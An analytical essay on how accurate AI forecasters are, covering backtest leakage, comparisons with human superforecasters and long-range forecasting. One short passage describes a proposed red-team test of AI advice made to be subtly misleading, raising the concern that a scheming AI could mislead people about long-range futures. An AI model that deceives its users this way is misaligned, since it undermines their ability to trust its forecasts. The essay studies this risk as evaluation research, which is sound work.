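Ambiguous questions do more harm in training than in a tournament, because nobody is there to dispute the resolution. Suppose an automatic resolver gets 5% of its answers wrong at random. Events with a true chance of 99% will then appear to happen only 94% of the time, and training will teach the model to forecast 94%. Trivial questions waste money, because if every attempt gives 99% and the event happens, the model learns nothing from comparing the attempts.

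Questions written after the event have their own biases. Paleka and colleagues explain that newspapers report surprising things that happened and rarely mention dull things that didn't. One dataset built from news reports asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues judged, subjectively by their own account, that more than 90% of the dataset's questions were over-specific in this way. They also found that even weak classifiers could get over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts.

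Training questions written from later news can leave out companies that failed. If a company closes in early 2025, newspapers soon stop writing about it, so a model that writes questions from that autumn's news is unlikely to ask about the company's revenue. A forecaster trained on these questions might underestimate how often companies fail. Developers can avoid this by writing questions before the outcome is known, but then they have to wait for the answers.

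### Keeping the answer hidden

Leakage is information from after the forecast date that reaches a forecaster during a backtest. Sometimes the question itself reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, then using the question for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the question has already resolved can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset, and at least 10% in another dataset, had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

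Search engines can also reveal information from after the cutoff date. They let users exclude pages published after a given date, but publishers edit old pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments show current news. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

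Search rankings can reveal information about later events even when the pages themselves are older. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 put the city's virology institute near the top, although most of the world only took an interest in it during the pandemic. Some developers therefore save their own copy of the web or a collection of news before the questions resolve. The later version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* uses an offline news collection for this reason.

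The model may still have learned some outcomes in its original training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data is supposed to end, but it is only approximate. When Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, it replied that it had no information about one, which fitted its official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a possible visit.

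One shortcut is to tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. The models did much better on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs than on questions that resolved afterwards, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. It worked best on business questions (91%) and worst on geopolitical ones (33%), perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars.

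Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem, because more than 98% of the explanations contained no reference to anything after the imposed cutoff. Models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references but had larger gaps than the others.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that a gap of this kind can arise without leakage. They scored five models only on questions that had resolved after the models' training cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, because a model's training data is more informative about the weeks just after its cutoff than about the following year. This may also explain some of the gap that Li and colleagues found.

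Li and colleagues do have better evidence. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek was slightly worse. This reversal is hard to explain without leakage, although DeepSeek's more recent background knowledge could account for part of its lead on the 2024 questions.

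Slight leakage can greatly distort a score. Suppose a model without leakage would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie show that moving halfway always removes three quarters of the error, because the score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome.

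Zhang and Stadie also offer ways to estimate the effect of leakage. Leakage should make accuracy drop suddenly at a model's cutoff, whereas legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Researchers can also compare the model with one whose training ended earlier. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the simple before-and-after comparison.

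### Early claims to match humans

Several projects used backtests to claim that AI had caught up with human forecasters. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. The lead was too small to rule out luck, and it depended on Platt scaling, a correction the researchers applied to the AI's forecasts but not to the crowd's. Without it, the AI scored 0.0999. Their system used date-restricted search and a filter to remove articles containing later information. Halawi soon reported informally that the result didn't replicate on a different set of questions.

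*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024) claimed that a small group of AI agents could forecast at human level without special training. FutureSearch, the company whose forecaster answered the question about colds, later criticised the paper's test for possible leakage.

*AIA Forecaster* made a more careful case. Its system scored 0.108 on resolved ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast. Its developers checked for leakage and found it in 1.65% of search results. If the leaks were spread at random, a forecast that draws on 30 results would have about a 39% chance of including at least one. Many leaked pages won't reveal the answer, so the effect could still be small. The developers also ran a live test on 64 market questions, but acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish their system's accuracy from the market's.

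The backtests therefore couldn't show whether the systems were better or worse than people, and for a while the systems looked less impressive in live tournaments.

### How cheap and reliable is the feedback?

For everyday development, backtesting is much better than waiting for new questions to resolve. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) calls live tournaments "the slowest feedback loop in AI". The company's test has 1,907 resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages saved before the outcome. FutureSearch can grade a new version of its forecaster on all of them within hours, at about $1 per question.

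Running both versions on the same questions makes the comparison fairly precise. FutureSearch's system beat the best single-model agent it was compared with by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003, on a score that combines yes-or-no and numerical questions. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. The tests can also show whether a change that helps one model helps others. Switching to the software supplied by the model's developer made GPT-5.5 more accurate, at about four times the cost, but made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at a comparable setting.

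Leakage matters less in these comparisons if it helps both versions equally. But a version that runs more searches may find more leaked pages, and a newer language model may have been trained on more of the outcomes. A team that keeps adjusting its system to one set of questions will also end up fitting the system to the quirks of that set. FutureSearch says that rankings in its backtests match those in live forecasting, but it still treats live tournaments as the final test.

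Developers can therefore get feedback easily from scorable questions, and it is reliable enough for choosing between versions of the same forecaster on questions that resolve within a few months. Comparing a forecaster with the best humans requires questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and developers still have to wait for those to resolve.

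## Are AI forecasters as accurate as the best humans?

By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claimed that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions". It cited ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, which both ask about events that haven't happened yet. This rules out most of the leakage that made the early parity claims unreliable. But a tie with humans means little until we know which humans took part, what information both sides could see, and how many questions they answered. The Cup is weak on who took part and on the number of questions. ForecastBench is better, and Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments provide the fairest comparison so far.

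### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data. The other half are market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and often concern one-off events.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. The institute considered it more important that Cassi's system had passed the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which suits language models, while market questions more often require judgement about something new.

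"Statistically indistinguishable" is a modest claim. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 41% chance that the two are equally accurate. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, so their results are less consistent with equal accuracy.

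The human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions in later rounds, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it takes a forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, reports that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's was −0.0220, which is slightly better.

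Dominus gives a 95% interval of −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. If the two scores are independent, these intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.024 on Cassi's lead of 0.0047, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0.02 in the superforecasters' favor to nearly 0.03 in Cassi's. A gap of 0.02 would matter, since that was the superforecasters' lead over the best AI on market questions in spring 2026 (0.039 against 0.059), when Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* called their edge "striking".

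Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, makes the fair point that the superforecasters in the 2024 baseline worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas the company's teams discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Research from the IARPA tournament found that teams beat individuals, so ForecastBench probably understates what superforecasters can do.

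The old baseline could also be unfair to the AI systems. The adjustment treats beating the market by 0.0173 as equally hard in 2024 and 2026. But prediction markets have since grown into a multi-billion-dollar industry, and their prices may have become harder to beat.

### What the market price contributes

ForecastBench gives participants a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the superforecasters saw one too. On ForecastBench's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculates that copying the market price would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi.

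Few AI systems match the market's accuracy. Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. The institute's baseline models score 51.5 without the market price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 when given it.

The market questions therefore mostly test whether a forecaster can improve on a good existing estimate. Two forecasters who stay close to the market price will get similar scores, even if one would be far more accurate than the other without seeing it. Half of the market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to disagree.

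Good Judgment raises the same worry about copying. It notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It also cites a *Financial Times* backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on those decisions. This is suggestive, but the backtest started in November 2024, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year.

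The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. This would solve the problem of relying on old forecasts, but Good Judgment warned that the other flaws would remain if the design stayed the same.

### Ten Pros against ten AI forecasters

FutureEval avoids several of these problems. Each season, a team of ten Pros answers some of the same questions as the AI forecasters, at the same time. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so the AI systems can't copy them.

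In spring 2026, 173 AI forecasters competed on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten AI forecasters that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer and combined their forecasts into a team forecast. If it had picked them by their results on the 99 shared questions, the team would have included systems that were merely lucky there, which would have made the AI team look more accurate than it was.

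The table shows how the AI team has done against the Pros. Negative scores mean that the Pros did better.

| Season | AI team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

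The summer score comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026), which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, from which the interval in the table is calculated.

The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap, so the AI team clearly improved between those seasons. But it may not have improved between spring and summer. Wilson finds that the change from −1.25 to −0.26 is far from significant (p = 0.784). The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence of a tie.

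An average near zero can also hide differences. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the AI team won, it often won by more. The AI team scored −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on 21 numerical ones. These samples are too small to show that AI is better on numerical questions, but the pattern is worth checking over several seasons.

The near-tie is between teams, and individual Pros still do very well. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual AI forecaster, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts explains some of the difference between the team and individual results. In the spring, the best individual AI forecaster scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten AI forecasters scored around −2.

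The individual rankings also favor forecasters who answer more questions, because they use total points. One of Preseen's systems averaged 23.2 points per question in the spring, slightly more than the Pro in fifth place, but it came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

Most AI forecasters are much worse than the Pros. Wilson combined all 274 of the summer's entrants into one team, which scored −12.08. Someone who wants forecasts as good as the AI team's would have to identify several of the best systems in advance and pay for all of them.

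The recent results fit the longer trend. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. This was for general models with a standard prompt, which lag behind specialised systems. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models. On that estimate, specialised systems would overtake the Pros by about autumn 2026.

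### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI forecaster won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two others came second and fifth. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given an AI a 15% chance of winning. Hindustan Times reports that hundreds of people and AI systems took part, forecasting things like the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

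The result does show that the best AI forecasters are better than the typical entrant. If AI systems made up a tenth of the field and everyone were equally skilled, AI systems would take the top two places only about 1% of the time. But Metaculus (2026) invites both new and experienced forecasters to the Cup, and those who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. Beating them is easier than beating ten Pros Metaculus chose for their track records.

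The Cup also has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. Suppose one forecaster is really better than another by 0.01 on the Brier score, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 50 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√50, or about 0.021, roughly twice the true gap. The worse forecaster will finish ahead roughly 32% of the time. The Cup uses a different score, but the same problem arises. In a field of hundreds, the winner very likely benefited from luck as well as skill.

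The rankings change a lot between seasons. Only two of the humans who finished in the top ten in the spring were in the top ten partway through the summer. One of Preseen's systems fell from the spring top ten to 40th.

Entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, which favours AI systems that can check every question every day. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose writer works with Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. That diligence is useful to anyone who needs a forecast, but it makes the Cup a less direct test of judgement. Although Preseen did well in the spring, the newsletter compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head competitions.

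### Profits from prediction markets

AI forecasters have also made money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch's $100,000 Kalshi portfolio grew by 6% between June and September.

We hear about these traders because they made money. People whose AI systems lost money have little reason to tell a journalist, so a few impressive profits can't show how well AI forecasters do on average.

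The Preseen developer probably had a real advantage, because luck alone would rarely turn $35 into $1.94 million. At fair odds, no betting strategy can raise a gambler's expected wealth above his original $35, so his chance of reaching $1.94 million is at most 35/1,940,000, or about 1 in 55,000. If a million people took the risks needed to try this, we should expect at most about 18 to succeed, and few people bet that way. FutureSearch's 6% could much more easily be luck.

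But traders can have an advantage without being more accurate than the best humans. They can look through thousands of markets and bet only where the price seems badly wrong, while forecasters in a tournament or a ministry have to answer the questions they are given. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, before slower traders correct the prices. The developer didn't expect to repeat his success, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits. Preseen failed to reach the top five in the summer Cup, where finding mispriced bets doesn't help.

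### How many questions would settle it?

Suppose, as in the Cup example, that the difference in Brier score between an AI forecaster and a human team has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question and that the true gap is 0.01. After n independent questions, the 95% interval around the average difference extends 1.96 × 0.15/√n in each direction. For the interval to exclude zero when the average comes out at 0.01, this margin has to be smaller than 0.01, so

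n > (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 864.

Even then, the test would miss the gap about half the time, because luck would push the average difference below 0.01 that often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the researchers would need about 1,770 questions. A gap of 0.02 would require a quarter as many. They would also need fewer questions if the two forecasters rarely disagreed, because the difference between their scores would vary less.

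These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but a forecaster who does well on one question about a war tends to do well on others about the same war. If every question belongs to a group of five, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, researchers need 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many questions, or about 1,900 instead of 864.

FutureEval's results give similar numbers. If the true head-to-head gap were 1.25 points, as measured in the spring season, and scores continued to vary as much, it would take about 810 questions to reach the same coin-toss standard. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that is nearly three years. By then, developers would have replaced all the AI systems, so the average would describe forecasters no longer in use.

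### What a tie can show

A small test will usually fail to find a difference even if one exists. If Metaculus had used only ten questions in 2025, it might well have found no significant difference between the Pros and an AI team that was about 20 points worse. So a high p-value can't establish that two forecasters are equally accurate.

To support a claim of equality, researchers have to run an equivalence test, which means deciding how large a gap would matter and then showing that the whole interval contains only smaller gaps. Suppose a ministry doesn't care about gaps of less than five head-to-head points. On a yes-or-no question, a five-point gap means typically giving the true outcome about 5% less probability. The spring season's results just pass this test, but the summer season's don't. If we average the two seasons and give more weight to the more precise one, the AI team's score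 is about −1.0, with an interval from roughly −4.1 to 2.1. The 2026 evidence therefore makes it unlikely that the Pros were more than about four points better, but it's still quite possible that either side had a two-point advantage.

ForecastBench adds some support because its weaknesses differ from FutureEval's. Its human forecasts are old and everyone can see a market price, while FutureEval has current, hidden human forecasts but few questions. On both tests, the best AI systems score close to the best humans. We can reasonably conclude that a team of the best AI forecasters is now about as accurate as a team of excellent human ones on public questions that resolve within a few months. Neither test shows that AI forecasters "beat" top humans, and neither provides much evidence about forecasts over several years.

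Human forecasters are also starting to use AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI like another professional forecaster. If other top forecasters do the same, AI progress will raise human scores too, and an AI system that ties with them will have matched people who had AI help. That is harder than matching the superforecasters of 2024, who had much weaker models to consult.

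Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of what happens is unpredictable and that people are already close to the limit. If AI and human scores stayed level for a few seasons, that would fit their view, especially if the underlying models kept getting better at other things. But AI forecasters still have flaws that developers could fix, which suggests they haven't reached their own limit yet. Telling the Future reports that they can't open some web pages that people can read, and that they sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

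Many users won't need to know whether AI or human forecasters are more accurate. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes about a week, while an AI forecast costs a few dollars and takes minutes. A government about to make one irreversible decision might pay for both, since even a small improvement in accuracy could be worth the money. Human forecasts for two hundred questions would cost over $2 million, which a gain of one or two points in accuracy is unlikely to justify.

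## Can AI forecasters be trusted on questions that take years to resolve?

The evidence that AI forecasts match those of top humans comes from questions that resolve within a few months, but many of the decisions these forecasts are supposed to improve have consequences that take years to appear. A government that signs a treaty on AI development wants to know whether its rivals will still be complying in 2036, and it can't learn much about whether to trust an AI's answer from the AI's record on quarterly car deliveries. A critic can therefore object that forecasting's big advantage over other epistemic tools, its quick and objective scoring, is greatest for the least important questions.

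Some important questions resolve soon, such as whether a rival company will release a dangerous model by the spring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, claim that better forecasts would save a massive number of lives in expectation even if they only helped over one to five years. But the tournaments cover shorter periods than that. The Metaculus Cup has a four-month horizon, and Hindustan Times reports that competent AI forecasters haven't been around long enough for a rigorous test over several years. Yann Riviere, the forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods that long. He may well be right, but this is an insider's impression that hasn't been tested.

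### One round of feedback per decade

A developer who learns from ten-day questions can forecast, see the outcomes, change the system and try again about 36 times a year, but only once a decade with ten-year questions. Suppose each round of feedback removes 2% of a forecaster's remaining avoidable error. About 48% (0.98³⁶) of the original avoidable error would remain after a year of ten-day questions, compared with 98% after ten years of ten-year questions.

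Asking more questions at once doesn't shorten the wait for results. An evaluator could pose 10,000 ten-year questions tomorrow, but she would learn nothing from their outcomes until 2036, when they would all resolve at once. She could also pose new ones every week, so that some would resolve every week from 2036 onwards, but each result would still describe a ten-year-old system. A ten-year forecast that an AI made in 2024 won't resolve until 2034, and by then nobody will be using that system.

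Backtesting removes the delay for short-range questions because developers can use a model whose training ended shortly before the events. To backtest a ten-year forecast, they need a good model trained only on data that is at least ten years old.

### Why a hundred questions can be worth fewer than two

Long-range questions also supply less evidence than their number suggests, because a single surprise can settle many of them. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about the world in 2036, covering things like electricity use, unemployment among programmers and military spending on AI. Nearly all of them depend on whether companies automate most AI research by 2030, which she thinks is 30% likely. If that happens, each of the 100 events has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. Assume she is right about all of this. Her best forecast for every question is then

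0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%.

If companies automate AI research, about 90 of the events will happen and her average Brier score will be about 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 she would have got by always answering 50%. If they don't, about 10 will happen and she will score about 0.15. Her forecasts, and her good reasons for them, are the same in both cases. The 100 outcomes mostly depend on whether companies automate AI research, so they are closer to one test of her forecasting than to 100.

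Statisticians can express this as an effective number of questions. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then n questions tell us about as much about a forecaster's calibration as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation in this example is about 0.6, so the 100 questions are worth about 1.7. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand questions are only worth about 10, and adding more can't push the number above 1/ρ, which is also 10.

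A single surprise can affect many short-range questions at once too, but each month brings new surprises. After three years of monthly questions, a forecaster has been tested on 36 sets of events that are at least partly separate. Ten-year questions that all open in 2026 depend on the same decade of events.

### How well people forecast over decades

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard of reliability given. Others were precise but hard to check. Researchers checking a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which only counted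 people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and few exercises included a simple benchmark, such as extending the existing trend, to show how hard the questions were. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever scored the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy. These problems leave open whether people can forecast decades ahead. Muehlhauser also looked into the common claim, from Philip Tetlock's earlier research, that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years, and found that the fall was smaller than he had assumed.

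Better evidence arrived when Tetlock's oldest questions resolved. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked on the topic professionally. The forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country.

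The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score for giving every country the same probability, equal to how often the event actually happened. This is a demanding benchmark because no forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
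| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

People can forecast some things 25 years ahead. On average, the nuclear experts gave a 72% chance to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within that time and 9% to those that didn't. The forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank faster on borders, from about a third less error at ten years to about an eighth less at 25, and expertise made no difference there.

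The nuclear result depends on very few events. The 25-year forecasts covered 42 questions, and five resolved "yes". Those five came from three countries, because the study counted Pakistan and North Korea twice, once for each group of forecasters. The countries' outcomes weren't independent either, since Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts put the chance over ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have had a worse average Brier score than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. With only one run of history, we can't use any scoring rule to determine whether the true risk was tiny or the world got lucky.

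The researchers chose slow-changing topics that experts already knew a good deal about, and they describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". AI is changing fast, and some of the most important questions about it concern events that have never happened. The study is therefore good evidence against the view that long-range forecasting is impossible, but it gives much less reason to trust a forecast about AI in 2050.

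### Finnveden's three horizons

In his essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden suggests a way for AI forecasters to improve on long-range questions without waiting for the answers. He expects developers to use different methods for different time horizons.

AI systems can write, answer and resolve their own questions about events in the next few days, such as what tomorrow's newspaper will report. This could produce so much data that a model learns rules of thumb nobody can put into words. That is acceptable for such short-range questions, because people can check the model's record to see whether the rules work.

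Forecasts one to twelve months ahead provide less data, but Finnveden thinks there will be enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work, and he calls this range a "lab" for longer-range forecasts. Developers could tell one system to start from base rates and another to argue from historical analogies, check that each follows its instructions, and compare their scores. They could then train models on examples of the reasoning that scored best.

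Finnveden assumes that for questions that take more than a year or so to resolve, developers will have no outcomes to train on and will have to rely on human feedback. The human raters would use what they had learned in the lab, so those lessons have to be understandable. A rater could apply the lesson that "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly" to a forecast about 2040, but not a 100,000-word prompt that gets good results for reasons nobody understands. The long-range forecaster could also consult the short- and medium-range ones, whose reliability developers would have measured.

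Finnveden would also use the lab to test whether people notice when an AI is misleading them. A red team (people who try to make a system fail) would train an AI to give advice that is as subtly misleading as possible. He says that if this advice led people to terrible medium-range forecasts, we should assume that a scheming AI could mislead us about the long range too.

### Does reasoning that works for months still work for years?

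The proposal depends on the lessons carrying over from months to years, and some of them probably won't. Suppose every treaty in a large set has a 0.5% chance of collapsing in any given month. Each treaty then has about a 3% chance of collapsing within six months and about a 45% chance (1 − 0.995¹²⁰) of collapsing within ten years. A forecaster who always says treaties will survive gets an average Brier score of 0.0296 on the six-month questions, while the best possible forecast gets 0.0287. The lab would barely notice the difference. On the ten-year questions, the same forecaster scores 0.45, far worse than answering 50%.

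Tetlock and colleagues observed something like this mistake in people. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their estimates for 10 and 25 years by less than a constant risk would imply. A language model can compound the risk correctly if someone tells it to. But the formula assumes that the risk stays the same each year, and whether it does is one of the things people most want to know about AI.

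The nuclear forecasts offer some support for Finnveden's approach. The experts were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25. On borders, they had no lead at five years and didn't gain one later. If this pattern is common, we could use medium-range scores to judge which subjects and which forecasters to trust over longer periods. But two subjects aren't enough to show that it is, and the experts' five-year lead on nuclear questions was only about 0.01.

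Developers could test part of the step by ranking twenty reasoning strategies according to their scores on one-month questions, then on twelve-month questions. If the order changes a lot, nobody should expect the lab's lessons to hold when the horizon grows another tenfold. A stable order would be encouraging, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes like the one about treaties, which only cause large errors after several years.

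The final stage also relies on human ratings. The lab can improve the raters, but it can't tell them what will happen in 2040, so the AI will learn any mistaken assumptions they share about the long run.

### Early indicators

Another option is to score forecasters on an early indicator, which is a short-term question whose answer bears on the long-term question. If the long-term question is whether the United States and China will have an AI treaty by 2036, the indicator might be whether formal talks begin by the end of 2027.

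A forecaster's score on an early indicator doesn't measure how well they judge its link to the long-term outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben both give a 50% chance that treaty talks will begin. Ann thinks a treaty is 60% likely if the talks begin and 10% likely if they don't. Ben thinks the talks hardly matter, and puts the chances at 25% and 20%. When the talks begin, both get a Brier score of 0.25. They now disagree about the treaty by 35 percentage points, and their scores don't help us choose between them.

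The link between a proxy and the long-run outcome can also change. For example, governments might agree to talks in order to put off a treaty. Karger and colleagues call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive" in the field of existential risk, where there are few past cases to show which indicators are reliable.

### Consistency checks

Researchers can also test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another as soon as it gives them. If an AI gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election, someone could bet against both at those odds. She would pay 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the Democrats lose, and 40 cents for the same bet against the Republicans. At least one party has to lose, so she would get back at least a dollar for her 80 cents.

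In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure inconsistency by the profit such a bettor could guarantee. They use ten rules of probability. The simplest is that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Another applies to conditional forecasts. If a treaty has a 40% chance of being signed, and a 50% chance of Senate approval if it is signed, the chance of both must be 20%.

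They applied the checks to eight language models, most of them under several sets of instructions, and compared the results with Brier scores on questions that resolved in the summer of 2024. On questions from forecasting platforms, inconsistency on the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. The simplest rule was much less useful, with a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate.

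Consistency and accuracy are related partly because better models tend to be better at both. Consistency could still be a useful way to compare forecasters, as long as nobody trains them to pass the checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks perfectly, including the simplest one. It fails the conditional rule, under which the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Its own answers imply 25% for both events, but it says 50%. This may be one reason the conditional rule is more informative.

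Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a model by correcting its inconsistencies. The corrected forecasts followed the rules used to correct them more closely, but they didn't reliably follow the other rules better or become more accurate. A forecaster's predictions for 2036 could also all fit together and still be badly wrong if they rested on a false assumption, such as that AI progress will stop next year.

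To test long-range forecasts, the researchers built 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028. OpenForecaster, a small model trained on questions from the daily news, became much more consistent on long-range questions after that training, which suggests that some of the benefit of short-range practice carries over. This doesn't show that its long-range accuracy improved too, because the correlation between consistency and accuracy comes from questions that resolved within months. Applying that correlation to forecasts for 2036 requires the same extrapolation from medium to long range as Finnveden's lab.

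### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. The organisers split people with strong track records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and wins a larger prize the closer she gets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest forecasts. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

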